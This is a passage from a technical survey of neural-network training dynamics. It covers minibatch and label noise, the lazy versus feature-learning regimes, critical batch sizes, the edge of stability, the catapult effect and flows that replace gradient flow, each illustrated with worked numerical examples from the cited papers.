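An unlucky series of batches could still carry the weights out of the region. Oberweis and Cayci (2025), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime*, address this with an SDE whose noise vanishes where the network fits the data. They track the first time the weights move far enough from their starting point that the kernel could become singular. Until then, the expected loss falls exponentially towards its minimum. If the output scale α is large enough, then with high probability the weights never move that far.

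The proof requires a limit on the curvature of the loss in the directions of the noise, relative to the learning rate, because steps that are too long can prevent convergence in mean square even when the noise vanishes at the solution. In the one-weight network with targets 1 and 2, full-batch descent converges for η up to 0.8, but with B = 1 the mean squared error grows once η exceeds about 0.59. At η = 0.7, drawing the second example multiplies the error by −1.8 and drawing the first multiplies it by 0.3. Most runs still converge, since one draw of each shrinks the error, but rare runs that draw the second example many times in a row have errors large enough to make the average grow.

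### Noise in the lazy and feature-learning regimes

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, calculated the noise exactly for networks that only multiply their input by a series of weight matrices. They assumed Gaussian inputs and a target matrix that the network learns one component at a time. If the kernel is frozen, the noise in the network's output along each component varies only with the remaining error, so it fades as the network fits the target.

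In the feature-learning regime it also depends on the current weights. Suppose that a component has strength s in the target and strength q in the network. With two layers, and under further assumptions about how the layers line up, the variance of the noise along it is proportional to

(η/B) (s − q)² q²

The noise is zero at q = 0, largest at q = s/2, and zero again once the network has learned the component. In a lazy network, by contrast, the noise only falls, along with the error. The experiments agreed qualitatively with this even when the assumptions about the layers held only approximately.

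### When the noise stays

The argument holds only if some weights fit every example SGD draws. It fails most obviously when two identical inputs have different targets, as in the one-weight network with targets 1 and 3.

Having too few weights has the same effect, as in the example with targets 1.1 and 1.9. Adding a second weight b, so that the output is wx + b, removes the floor, because w = 0.8 and b = 0.3 fit both examples. But it also makes fitting slower, because the two feature vectors, (1, 1) and (2, 1), point in similar directions and λ/n is therefore only 0.073. With η = 0.2, the guaranteed factor per step is 0.985, and a hundredfold reduction in the mean squared error may take about 310 steps.

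Minibatch noise still goes to zero when a fixed training set contains wrong labels, provided the network has enough weights to fit them. It stays above zero when the model cannot fit the wrong labels, or when the labels change randomly from step to step. Ziyin and colleagues studied linear regression with far more examples than weights and random label errors of variance σ². For a small learning rate η and batch size B, the variance of each weight settles at about ησ²/(2B), whatever the curvature. Corlouer and colleagues likewise found a spread proportional to η/B when the labels contained noise.

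Noise usually persists on a fresh stream of data too, because new examples contain errors that the network cannot have fitted in advance. Avetisyan, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science*, illustrate this with repeated measurements of one unknown number, each with an independent error of variance σ². Even the correct answer has an average squared loss of σ². With a constant learning rate, SGD keeps moving the weight towards the latest measurement. But if the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate at step k is 1/k, the weight is exactly the average of the first k measurements, and its variance falls to σ²/k. If the labels have no errors and the network can represent the rule behind them, the noise can vanish on fresh data as well, as it does in the noiseless version of Corlouer and colleagues' model.

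Penalties on large weights also keep the training loss above zero, since the best weights then no longer fit the data exactly. Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, prove that SGD on deep linear networks with this penalty converges to the set of points with zero gradient when the learning rate falls to zero. They add the penalty because proving that the weights stay bounded without it is still an open problem, even for these simple networks.

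Cross-entropy is different because its minimum lies at infinity. For a single positive example with output w, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)) and the slope is −1/(1 + e^w). When the loss is small, the two are almost equal in size, so the noise shrinks in proportion to L rather than √L. It shrinks slowly, however, because under gradient flow from w = 0 the weight grows only as the logarithm of the training time. At t = 1,000, the weight is about 6.9 and the loss is about 0.001. Neither the distance argument above nor the theorem of Schliserman and Koren applies, because both assume a minimum at a finite distance. If the network cannot separate the classes, the minimum is usually finite, but the loss there is positive and the noise remains.

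### Slow motion along the zero-loss set

When an overparameterised network reaches zero loss, it could still move to other weights that fit the data equally well. Minibatch noise cannot move it there, because that noise is zero everywhere on the zero-loss set, but *label noise* and *dropout* can. Label noise, when used deliberately in training, adds a fresh random error to each target at every step. Dropout switches off randomly chosen hidden units at each step. Both still add noise when the undisturbed network fits the data perfectly.

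The earlier two-weight network, with output ab and target 1, shows what label noise does. A gradient descent step with residual r replaces a by a − ηrb and b by b − ηra, so

a² − b² becomes (a² − b²)(1 − η²r²)

On the curve ab = 1 with exact targets, r is zero and the weights don't change. If each step adds an error of variance σ² to the target, r² averages about σ², so a² − b² shrinks by a fraction of about η²σ² per step. The weights move along the curve towards (1, 1), where the sharpness a² + b² is lowest. With η = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, halving a² − b² takes nearly 700,000 steps, while reaching the curve takes on the order of 1/η = 100 steps.

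*Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier, 2024) derives these timescales for general losses in the limit of small learning rates. For learning rate η and injected noise of variance σ², dropout takes about 1/(ησ²) steps to move the weights along the zero-loss set, and label noise takes about 1/(η²σ²). With η = 0.01 and σ² = 0.01, that is 10,000 steps for dropout and a million for label noise.

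Label noise and dropout also favour different solutions. Label noise lowers the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. In networks with one hidden layer, dropout on the hidden units lowers the sum of the squared contributions that the units make to the output. If two units together have to produce an output of 1, contributions of ½ and ½ have a smaller sum of squares than 1 and 0, so dropout favours splitting the output evenly between them.

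Minibatch noise produces no motion on either timescale. Shalova and colleagues prove this for a version of SGD that includes each example in the batch independently, so the batch size varies. They conclude that the network needs some other source of noise to keep improving after it has fitted the data. Dropout and label noise produce the same form of motion with minibatches as without them.

The theorem applies only in the limit of small learning rates and to weights already near the zero-loss set. Minibatch noise could still influence where on the set a run first arrives, and large steps could still destabilise a sharp solution. The theorem also implies that a network at zero loss stays lazy if minibatches are the only source of noise, whereas label noise can eventually change its kernel. In the two-weight network, moving the weights from (2, ½) to (1, 1) lowers the kernel from 4.25 to 2.

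## How much noise takes a network out of the lazy regime

Minibatch noise dies out once a network fits its training data, but by then it may have moved the weights far from their initial values. A network that would be lazy under gradient flow can therefore learn features under SGD if the noise is strong enough. In *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023) measured how strong the noise must be by training image classifiers with different output scales α, temperatures T = η/B and training set sizes n.

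### Training to exactly zero loss

They used two-class tasks, separating even from odd digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and animals from everything else in CIFAR-10. They trained a fully connected network with five hidden layers and two convolutional networks, one with three hidden layers and one with nine. Convolutional networks slide the same small filters across the whole image.

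Write y = ±1 for the label and F for the network's output minus its initial output. The *hinge loss* on one example is then

max(0, 1/α − yF)

The loss on an example is zero once yF reaches the *margin*, 1/α. When α is large, the margin is small, so a tiny change in the weights is enough to fit the data and gradient flow is lazy. Each run continued until the loss was exactly zero and the weights stopped moving, so differences between runs do not come from a limit on the number of steps.

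An example's gradient shrinks with its residual under squared loss, but under the hinge loss it stays at −y∇f until the example reaches the margin and is zero afterwards. If 1% of the examples are still below the margin, about 85% of batches of 16 contain none of them and leave the weights unchanged. A batch with one such example moves the weights by (η/B)∇f = T∇f, however close the example is to its margin. That step changes the output on the example by about T‖∇f‖², which can be thousands of times the margin when α is large.

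### How far the weights move

For the lazy regime, Sclocchi and colleagues set α = 32,768 and B = 16 and changed the temperature through the learning rate. They measured the distance between the final and initial weights as a fraction of the initial weights' length, and called it Δw. Three power laws fitted the results:

Δw ∝ Tᵖ n^q

training time ∝ T n^b

threshold temperature ∝ n^(−a)

The threshold temperature is the one above which the test error starts to improve.

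| Network and task | p | q | b | q/p | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Larger convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Larger convolutional, MNIST | 0.75 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Smaller convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Smaller convolutional, MNIST | 0.9 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

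With a = 0.5, four times as much data halves the temperature at which a network leaves the lazy regime. Sclocchi and colleagues found the exponents by rescaling the curves for different n until they coincided, which gives each exponent to within about ±0.2. Four times the data could therefore lower the threshold to between 38% and 66% of its original value.

The number of steps is the training time divided by η. Under the law for training time, the temperature therefore cancels at a fixed batch size, and the number of steps depends only on n. Four times as much data takes between five and eight times as many steps. For the fully connected network on MNIST, the training error at first fell along the same curve for every n, but it reached zero later for larger training sets.

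Sclocchi and colleagues identify the threshold with the point where the network leaves the lazy regime, which they take to happen when Δw is of order 1. If this is right, the threshold is where Tᵖn^q reaches a fixed value, so it should fall as n^(−q/p). In the table, q/p agrees with the measured a within the error. The test error curves also support this, since those for different n turn at different temperatures but at about the same Δw.

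The change in the tangent kernel measures laziness more directly than the size of the weight change does. Sclocchi and Wyart (2023), in *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent*, measured how much the kernel on 128 training examples changed between the start and end of training. The margin was again 1/32,768, small enough for gradient flow to be lazy. The relative change in the kernel grew with T for both a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

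At small α the network is in the feature-learning regime from the start. The weights have to grow a lot to reach the margin, and this growth does not depend on T. For the fully connected network on MNIST, it scales only as n^0.1. The threshold here is the temperature at which the movement due to noise exceeds this growth. It falls as n^(−0.7) for the fully connected network on MNIST, n^(−0.9) for the same network on CIFAR-10, and n^(−0.5) for the larger convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

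### What happened to the test error

Leaving the lazy regime did not always help. With 1,024 training examples and large α, a higher temperature made the fully connected network slightly worse on MNIST at first, and then better just before training became unstable. The larger convolutional network on CIFAR-10 only got worse. With more training data, its error rose as the temperature increased, then began to fall at the threshold.

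The lowest test errors came from networks with small α, at a fixed fraction of the highest stable temperature. That highest temperature did not depend on α in the lazy regime, but in the feature-learning regime it scaled as α^(2/3) for the fully connected network and α^(4/5) for the larger convolutional one. In that regime, the fully connected network's error started to improve at the threshold. The convolutional network's error improved more with temperature as n grew, but its error curves also changed shape, so Sclocchi and colleagues could not read a threshold from them.

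In some simple regression models, SGD noise has the same effect as smaller initial weights. In the convolutional network on 1,024 images, however, lowering α and raising T both lead out of the lazy regime, but lowering α reduced the test error and raising T increased it. Sclocchi and colleagues do not settle what determines whether noise improves or worsens performance.

### Why noise makes the useful weight grow

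Sclocchi and Wyart explain the power laws with a *perceptron*, a model whose output is a weighted sum of its d inputs, f = w·x/√d. The label is the sign of the first input, x₁, and the other inputs are random. Only the first weight, w₁, is therefore useful. The other weights should ideally be zero, and u is the length of the vector they form.

An example whose first input has size |x₁| reaches the margin if the useful weight outweighs whatever the irrelevant weights contribute in the wrong direction:

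w₁ ≥ (√d/α + cu) / |x₁|

where c is a random number of order 1 that differs between examples. Suppose √d/α = 0.001, c = 1 and |x₁| = 0.1. Without irrelevant weights, w₁ has to be 0.01. With u = 0.0001 it has to be 0.011, which is hardly different, but with u = 0.1 it has to be 1.01. Once cu is much larger than √d/α, the required w₁ is proportional to u and the margin no longer matters.

A random step of length s at right angles to a vector of length u lengthens the vector by about s²/(2u), so noise increases u, but by less as u grows. The average gradient reduces u at a rate that does not depend on u, because the hinge gradient has a fixed size. The two effects balance when u is proportional to T√d, where T is the temperature. On the earlier parabola, the gradient was proportional to the displacement, so the jitter grew only as √T.

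Substituting u ∝ T√d into the condition gives, up to constants,

w₁ ≈ √d (1/α + T) / |x₁|

SGD noise is negligible when T is well below the margin 1/α, and training then behaves like gradient descent. At larger T, the useful weight is proportional to T.

The training set size n affects w₁ through |x₁|, because the hardest example to fit is the one closest to the boundary between the classes. Sclocchi and Wyart assume that the density of examples near the boundary is proportional to |x₁|^χ, so a larger χ means fewer difficult examples. The chance that an example lies within s of the boundary is then proportional to s^(1+χ), so the closest of n examples is about n^(−1/(1+χ)) away. This gives w₁ ∝ T n^q with q = 1/(1+χ).

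The training time follows from how slowly w₁ grows. As training goes on, fewer examples remain below the margin, and those that do have a small x₁ and contribute little to w₁. The ratio w₁/u therefore grows only as (t/T)^(1/(3+χ)). It has to reach about n^(1/(1+χ)), so

t ∝ T n^((3+χ)/(1+χ))

For the CIFAR-10 task, earlier work on kernel regression had estimated χ = 1.5. With this value, the perceptron model predicts an exponent of 0.4 for the growth of the weights and 1.8 for the training time. The networks' weight exponents of 0.5 to 0.6 agreed with this within error, but their time exponents were lower than predicted, at 1.3 to 1.5.

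The perceptron is linear in its weights, so it is lazy at every temperature. A deep network with a small margin (0.00003 in the experiments with α = 32,768) has two temperature thresholds. Around T = 1/α, noise starts to determine where the weights end up, although the network may still be lazy. At the much higher temperature where T n^q is of order 1, the weights move far enough to end the lazy regime.

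Between the two thresholds, noise changes the solution that a lazy network trained with hinge loss reaches. The hinge loss is zero for a whole region of weights, and noisier runs stop further inside it. With squared loss, SGD and full-batch descent end at the same weights in a lazy network.

Under gradient flow, the weights move by about 1/α, where α is the output scale, so a large enough α always makes training lazy. When SGD noise dominates, the movement is instead proportional to T and does not depend on α, so raising α further does not keep the network lazy unless T falls too.

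### Three regimes of batch size and learning rate

The temperature T = η/B stops being the right measure when the batch size B and the learning rate η are both large. The first step alone increases the perceptron's useful weight by an amount proportional to η. In the noise-dominated regime, the final useful weight is proportional to Tn^q = ηn^q/B. The two are equal at a *critical batch size* of about n^q. With larger batches, the first step overshoots the weight that noise would have produced and sets the final size of the weights.

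| Regime | Where it holds in the perceptron | Final useful weight scales as |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | η below both B/α and n^q/α | n^q/α |
| Noise-dominated | B below n^q and T above 1/α | T n^q |
| First-step-dominated | B above n^q and η above n^q/α | η |

All the boundaries omit constants. They meet at B = n^q and η = n^q/α, where the three expressions for the useful weight are equal.

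This critical batch size differs from that of Ma and colleagues, beyond which larger batches no longer save many steps. Below the critical batch size of Sclocchi and Wyart, runs with the same temperature end with similar weights, so the linear scaling rule works. Their critical batch size also grows with the training set, by a factor of about 1.6 for ten times the data if q = 0.2 and about 2.5 if q = 0.4.

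In the perceptron's map of the regimes, full-batch training with a large learning rate gave the lowest test error. If χ is at least 1, training with a big enough batch can fit every example in one step, and the test error is then lower than the 1/n of the noise-dominated regime. With χ = 1 and n = 16,384, full-batch training reached nearly zero loss in a single step.

Sclocchi and Wyart looked for the same three regimes in deep networks, again with a margin of 1/32,768. They trained a fully connected network with five hidden layers of 128 units on 32,768 MNIST images, and a convolutional network on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. A deep network has no single useful weight, so they measured the *alignment*, the average of label times output over test images. At large learning rates, the alignment depended on η/B for small batches and on η alone for large batches. At small learning rates, it depended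 on neither. The test error changed across the same boundaries. For large batches, the alignment built up within a few steps, compared with one step in the perceptron.

The critical batch size grew as n^0.2 on MNIST and n^0.4 on CIFAR-10. Solving q = 1/(1+χ) for χ, where q is the exponent, gives about 4 for MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. Independent estimates from kernel regression were 6 and 1.5, which supports the link between the critical batch size and the difficulty of the data reasonably well.

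To see why leaving the lazy regime can help, Sclocchi and Wyart trained the fully connected network on the perceptron's data, where only one of 128 inputs matters. They measured the ratio between the size of the first-layer weights on that input and the size of the weights on the others. This ratio starts at 1 and would stay there in a lazy network. As T increased, the test error started to fall at the temperature where the ratio rose above 1. The network had learned to give the relevant input more weight, a simple form of feature learning.

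With a margin of 1 instead of 1/32,768, the fully connected network's outputs must first grow a lot, which the perceptron does not describe. The critical batch size still scaled as a power of n, with exponent 0.4 for the fully connected network and 0.5 for the convolutional one. At n = 16,384, noise-dominated SGD gave the lowest test error in both networks. Stopping each run at its best test error preserved the advantage of noise-dominated SGD in the fully connected network but removed it in the convolutional one, where noise had therefore helped only by limiting overfitting.

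### Other losses, optimisers and larger networks

Sclocchi and colleagues repeated the lazy-regime experiments on the fully connected MNIST network with cross-entropy loss. This loss never reaches zero, so they used the weights with the lowest validation error. All the exponents were the same as with the hinge loss. This is some evidence that the power laws do not depend on the hinge loss, but it covers only one network and one task.

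*Momentum*, which adds a fraction m of the previous step to each new one, acted in the perceptron like a learning rate of η/(1 − m). With m = 0.9, the irrelevant weights ended ten times larger, and the three regimes remained when the learning rate was adjusted this way. *Weight decay*, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, does change the regimes. It caps the growth of the useful weight, and after a training time of about one over its strength, large-batch runs end where small-batch runs with the same temperature do, so the first-step-dominated regime exists only for runs that stop earlier.

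Sclocchi and Wyart did not study adaptive optimisers such as Adam. These optimisers rescale each batch's gradient before using it, so η/B may not measure their noise. The threshold may therefore differ for language models, which people usually train with adaptive optimisers.

The experiments also covered only two-class problems with at most a few tens of thousands of images and a constant learning rate. In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) trained larger networks, including convolutional networks, ResNet-18s and vision transformers. They used plain SGD and varied the output scale over ten orders of magnitude. Transformers trained on large datasets also reached the lazy limit when the output scale was large enough. In that limit, networks with different output scales had the same loss curves.

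But Atanasov and colleagues used fresh examples at every step, so their experiments do not test the mechanism behind the n^(−0.5) law, which is the difficulty of fitting the last few examples in a fixed training set. They chose fresh data partly because Vyas and colleagues had found that minibatch noise matters little in that setting. The law may matter most when a network trains repeatedly on a modest training set until it fits the data.

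### Label noise

Label noise does not fade when the network fits its data, so given enough steps it can take a network out of the lazy regime even at a low temperature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a network with output Σ aᵢ(uᵢ·x), where uᵢ and aᵢ are the input and output weights of the i-th of m hidden units. The network has no activation function and is trained on squared loss with one example per step, and each step adds an error of +σ or −σ to the label.

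The mechanism is the one from the earlier two-weight network. If r is the residual including the label error, a step changes the difference between the squared input and output weights of a unit by

η²r² (aᵢ²‖x‖² − (uᵢ·x)²)

The initial output weights are about 1/√m in size and the input weights have length about 1, so in a wide network the second term is much larger than the first and the input weights shrink. Since r² averages at least σ², the squared length of uᵢ falls by about η²σ² per step.

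Zhang and colleagues call a network lazy as long as every uᵢ stays within 1/√m of its starting point. At the rate above, the weights take about 1/(η²σ²√m) steps to move that far. The theorem gives 384√(log m) times this number, and the result holds for all units at once with probability at least 1 − O(1/m). Wider networks leave the lazy regime sooner partly because the definition of lazy gets stricter as m grows.

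The theorem assumes a width of at least about 1/√η, bounded inputs, a solution that fits all the examples and has a length of at most m^(−1/4), and a learning rate below 1/C⁹⁶ for a large constant C. Even if C were only 2, the learning rate would have to be below about 10⁻²⁹. So the theorem establishes the direction of the effect, but its numbers do not describe practical training.

Zhang and colleagues analyse what happens after the network leaves the lazy regime in two simplified steps. They first replace the training of the output weights with a random back-and-forth motion and show that the average squared length of the input weights falls to at most √η within 1/η² steps. They then switch to noiseless gradient descent from small weights and show that the units turn towards the solution's direction and converge to it. In simulations of the full algorithm, the weights also shrank first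 and then aligned.

Earlier theory reached a similar conclusion for models that are linear in their input but not in their weights. *Shape Matters* (2020) proves that SGD with enough label noise and a suitable learning rate schedule can recover the true solution from arbitrarily large initial weights. Gradient flow from the same weights would stay lazy and might end far from that solution. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) shows that if only k of the d true coefficients are nonzero, label-noise SGD that starts in the lazy regime needs about k ln d training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, while gradient descent needs a number proportional to d. For k = 10 and d = 10,000, these expressions are about 92 and 10,000, before constants.

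For practical networks, the evidence comes from small experiments. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) starts from a network that full-batch gradient descent had trained to 100% training accuracy but only 76% test accuracy. Label noise then moved the network to a flatter solution that matched the test accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether label noise takes a network out of the lazy regime. They trained WideResNets, a family of wide image classifiers, with the scaling that makes wide networks lazy. They used only 64 CIFAR-10 images because the computation needed for the tangent kernel grows quickly with the number of images. The loss curves were close to those of the linear approximation when the labels were clean, but adding label noise clearly separated the curves and shrank the first layer's weights, as the theory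 predicts. Both runs used full-batch descent, so minibatch noise cannot explain the difference.

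## Where the small-learning-rate description stops holding

Full-batch gradient descent has no minibatch noise, but it can still leave the path of gradient flow because its steps have a finite length. The steps are stable only while the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, stays below 2/η. In most networks the sharpness rises during training until it reaches that limit.

### Sharpness rises until it reaches 2/η

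In the run at η = 2/600 described earlier, Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness rose almost throughout training but never reached the limit of 600. They call this rise *progressive sharpening*.

Cohen and colleagues then trained the same network at η = 0.01, which lowers the sharpness limit to 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights swung back and forth along the steepest direction, with each swing larger than the last. After about 215 steps the swings were large enough to make the loss jump. On a parabola they would have kept growing, but here the loss soon fell again. For the rest of the run the sharpness hovered at or just above 200, while the loss jumped up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. They named this phase the *edge of stability*.

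They saw the same pattern in all eleven small networks they trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, in a transformer trained on text and in three standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10. The one difference with cross-entropy is that the sharpness usually falls near the end of training, because the loss has little curvature where the network's predictions are confident.

Cohen and colleagues showed in one experiment that the learning rate limits the sharpness. They trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness had settled near 200, then cut the learning rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped only at the new limit of 300. On a parabola, a momentum of 0.9 raises the limit from 2/η to 3.8/η, and in each run with momentum the sharpness levelled off at the corresponding value.

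### What counts as a small learning rate

The sharpness curves for different learning rates coincided when plotted against training time, until each reached its own limit of 2/η. Gradient descent therefore followed gradient flow while the sharpness was below that limit, even when the learning rate was not tiny. A learning rate counts as "small" if it is below 2 divided by the highest sharpness that gradient flow would reach. With a larger η, gradient descent follows gradient flow only until the sharpness reaches 2/η.

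Keeping η below 2 divided by the sharpness can require a very small learning rate. For a VGG network, a convolutional image classifier, the sharpness along gradient flow rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so η would have to be below 0.0009. Reaching 99% training accuracy took 14.91 units of gradient-flow time, or at least 16,622 steps at such a learning rate. With η = 0.16 the network got there in 329 steps, but it left the gradient flow path once the sharpness reached 12.5, about double its initial value.

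Gradient descent did not stay close to gradient flow in the transformer or in a deep linear network, even below the limit. In the networks where it did, the agreement is closer than theory can explain. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* that the known bounds on the gap grow exponentially with training time, far faster than the gap they measured.

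### How the oscillation lowers the sharpness

A loss with two weights shows why the swings do not grow forever:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − εy

This is a valley with its floor along x = 0. The curvature across the valley is y, and the floor slopes gently down towards larger y, so descending the valley makes it sharper. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights to

x′ = (1 − ηy) x

y′ = y + η(ε − ½x²)

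With η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, the limit on y is 6.67, and a run goes through the following cycle:

1. While x is tiny, y rises by 0.003 per step.
2. Once y passes 6.67, x grows. At y = 6.7, each step multiplies x by −1.01, so x changes sign at every step and gets 1% larger.
3. When the size of x exceeds √(2ε) = 0.14, the second equation starts to lower y. At x = 0.3, y falls by about 0.01 per step.
4. When y is back below 6.67, x shrinks. After its size drops below 0.14, y rises again.

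Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) show in *Self-Stabilization* that networks contain the same feedback. Suppose the weights are a distance x from the valley floor along the steepest direction u. If S is the sharpness, the gradient there is approximately

∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

The middle term changes sign with x, so it cancels over two steps. The last term contains x², so it has the same sign at every step and pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. On a quadratic loss, ∇S is zero, so nothing stops the oscillations.

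Let α be the rate at which gradient flow would raise the sharpness and β the squared length of ∇S. The sharpness starts to fall once x exceeds √(2α/β). On average, gradient descent behaves as if it were minimising the loss subject to the sharpness not exceeding 2/η. Damian and colleagues prove this for a single unstable direction, assuming that the sharpness would otherwise keep rising. Real networks often have several unstable directions at once, and the swings along them interact.

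### Frozen kernels and the catapult

A lazy network with squared loss has an almost constant kernel, so its sharpness hardly changes. Cohen and colleagues found that progressive sharpening weakens as networks get wider. In the infinite-width limit, training is stable if η is below 2/S₀, where S₀ is the starting sharpness, and diverges if η is above it.

A wide network of finite width can survive a learning rate above this limit. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) show how in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, using a linear network with m hidden units and one example with input 1 and target 0. The output is f = u·v/√m, where u and v are the lists of input and output weights, and the kernel is K = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/m. One step of gradient descent gives exactly

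f′ = (1 − ηK + η²f²/m) f

K′ = K + (ηf²/m)(ηK − 4)

With m = 1 this is the earlier two-weight network with its target changed to 0. In a wide network the terms divided by m are negligible at first, so K stays constant and f shrinks or grows as in a linear model. If η is between 2/K and 4/K, f grows until f² is comparable to m. By then the second equation lowers K substantially, and once ηK drops below 2, f shrinks to zero. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the *catapult* effect. If η is above 4/K, the second equation raises K instead, and training diverges.

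For m = 1,000, η = 1.5, K = 2 and f = 1 at the start, the equations give:

| Step | Output f | Loss | Kernel K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 99 | 1.87 |
| 5 | −19.2 | 185 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 37 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.17 |

K ends at about 0.12, far below its stability limit of 1.33. Here f roughly doubles at each step until it is near √m, so a network with a million units would need about five more steps. Since the number of steps grows as the logarithm of the width, the catapult doesn't contradict the theorem of Jacot and colleagues, which applies when the training time stays fixed as the width grows.

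Experiments with squared loss on a ReLU network for handwritten digits and a WideResNet for CIFAR-10 agreed with this description. The largest kernel eigenvalue stayed constant at learning rates below 2/S₀, but at higher rates it fell while the loss rose and then recovered within ten steps. The upper limit on the learning rate for ReLU networks was about 12/S₀, higher than in the model. For the WideResNet, the lower and upper limits were about 0.18 and 1.1.

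A network can become lazy again after a catapult. Lewkowycz and colleagues linearised a digit classifier after 10 training steps. For learning rates η up to about 4/S₀, the linear model reached the same accuracy as the full network. So a linear approximation can fail at the initial weights but work well for most of the run.

The catapult happens when the sharpness is too high for the learning rate at the start of training, whereas at the edge of stability the sharpness rises to the limit during training. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the edge of stability may be an endless series of small catapults.

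### Replacements for gradient flow

Gradient flow has no learning rate, so it cannot explain why the sharpness stops rising at 2/η. The newer flows in the table replace the jagged path of gradient descent with a smooth one and describe the oscillation separately.

| Model | What it keeps track of | Sharpness on reaching 2/η |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | The weights | Usually keeps rising |
| Central flow | The average position and the covariance of the swings | Stops exactly at 2/η |
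| Rod flow | The midpoint of two consecutive positions and a matrix for their separation | Fluctuates, then settles |
| Edge flow | The centre, direction and size of the swings | Overshoots, then settles |

Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived the *central flow* by averaging over the swings. With one unstable direction, it is

dw/dt = −∇L − ½σ²∇S

where σ² is the variance of the swings. The flow chooses σ² = 2α/β, the only value that keeps the sharpness at 2/η. In the valley example, σ² is 0.02 and y stays at 6.67. If no direction is unstable, σ² is zero and gradient flow returns. The loss along the central flow never rises, even where the actual loss has spikes. The model also predicts the average loss of gradient descent, which is higher by σ²/η because the weights spend their time on the walls of the valley.

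In a test of the central flow on a vision transformer, trained on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached its limit at about step 2,900. From then on, gradient descent drifted away from gradient flow but stayed close to the central flow, which also predicted the size of the oscillations along each of three unstable directions. Similar tests on other architectures also succeeded. The central flow is less accurate at very large learning rates and after large loss spikes, and its errors build up more often with cross-entropy loss.

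*Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) treats two consecutive positions of gradient descent as the ends of a rod, whose midpoint moves according to the average of the gradients at the two ends. Rod flow takes much less computation than the central flow, which solves an optimisation problem at every step. Regis and Chewi tested both on three small networks, starting them only after the turbulent arrival at the edge of stability. Both stayed orders of magnitude closer to gradient descent than gradient flow did. Rod flow tracked gradient descent more closely than the central flow on a convolutional network, and somewhat less closely on a fully connected network and a transformer.

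Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, uses three equations. The centre moves with the average gradient at the two ends of a swing, the direction turns towards the steepest one, and the size x of the swing follows

dx/dt = (S − 2/η) x

Because x takes time to grow, the sharpness overshoots the limit before it settles, as it does in real training. Central flow reacts instantly, so it misses this overshoot. In Marion's comparison, on a convolutional network trained with 1,000 images, the two flows stayed closer to each other than to gradient descent. A coarse simulation of edge flow takes about three times as much compute as gradient descent. A finer simulation removed the loss spike at the onset without changing how the sharpness settled, which suggests that the spike comes from taking too long a step through a sharp bend.

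The flows differ mainly in how much they average out. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) models the loss as a steep valley plus a gentle slope of size ε, and separates three time scales. The weights cross the valley at every step, the sharpness cycles over about 1/√ε steps, and the weights drift along the valley over about 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, the cycle takes about 100 steps and the drift about 10,000. As ε goes to zero at a fixed learning rate, gradient descent approaches the central flow. If η went to zero instead, the edge of stability would never appear, because the stability limit 2/η would rise above any sharpness the network reaches. Berthier's derivation is a formal expansion, not a proof, and it assumes that the limiting path stays in the stable region.

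In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) show that rod flow averages only over the swings from step to step, while central flow also averages over the cycles in sharpness. They also correct an error in the original rod flow, so that it now follows training through the onset of the edge of stability, and extend both flows to momentum and Adam. (Schmid and Murray's equations also recover the 2/η threshold, but they describe the spread of many noisy runs.)

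### Low, middle and high learning rates

Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, mapped what happens before the limit. They trained three small networks on CIFAR-10 with batches of 4,096, using ten optimisers and learning rates from 10⁻⁷ upwards, for 200,000 steps each. To compare the optimisers, they multiplied each learning rate by the total weight that the optimiser gives to a gradient over time, which is 10 for a momentum of 0.9. They found three regimes:

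- **Low:** the sharpness ended below its starting value and the loss hardly fell. All the optimisers gave nearly identical curves, as they would if they all followed gradient flow.
- **Middle:** the loss fell much further and progressive sharpening set in. The optimisers still agreed at first. Near the upper end, consecutive gradients stopped pointing the same way and gradient flow was no longer accurate.
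- **High:** the sharpness was inversely proportional to the rescaled learning rate, with a constant that depended on the optimiser.

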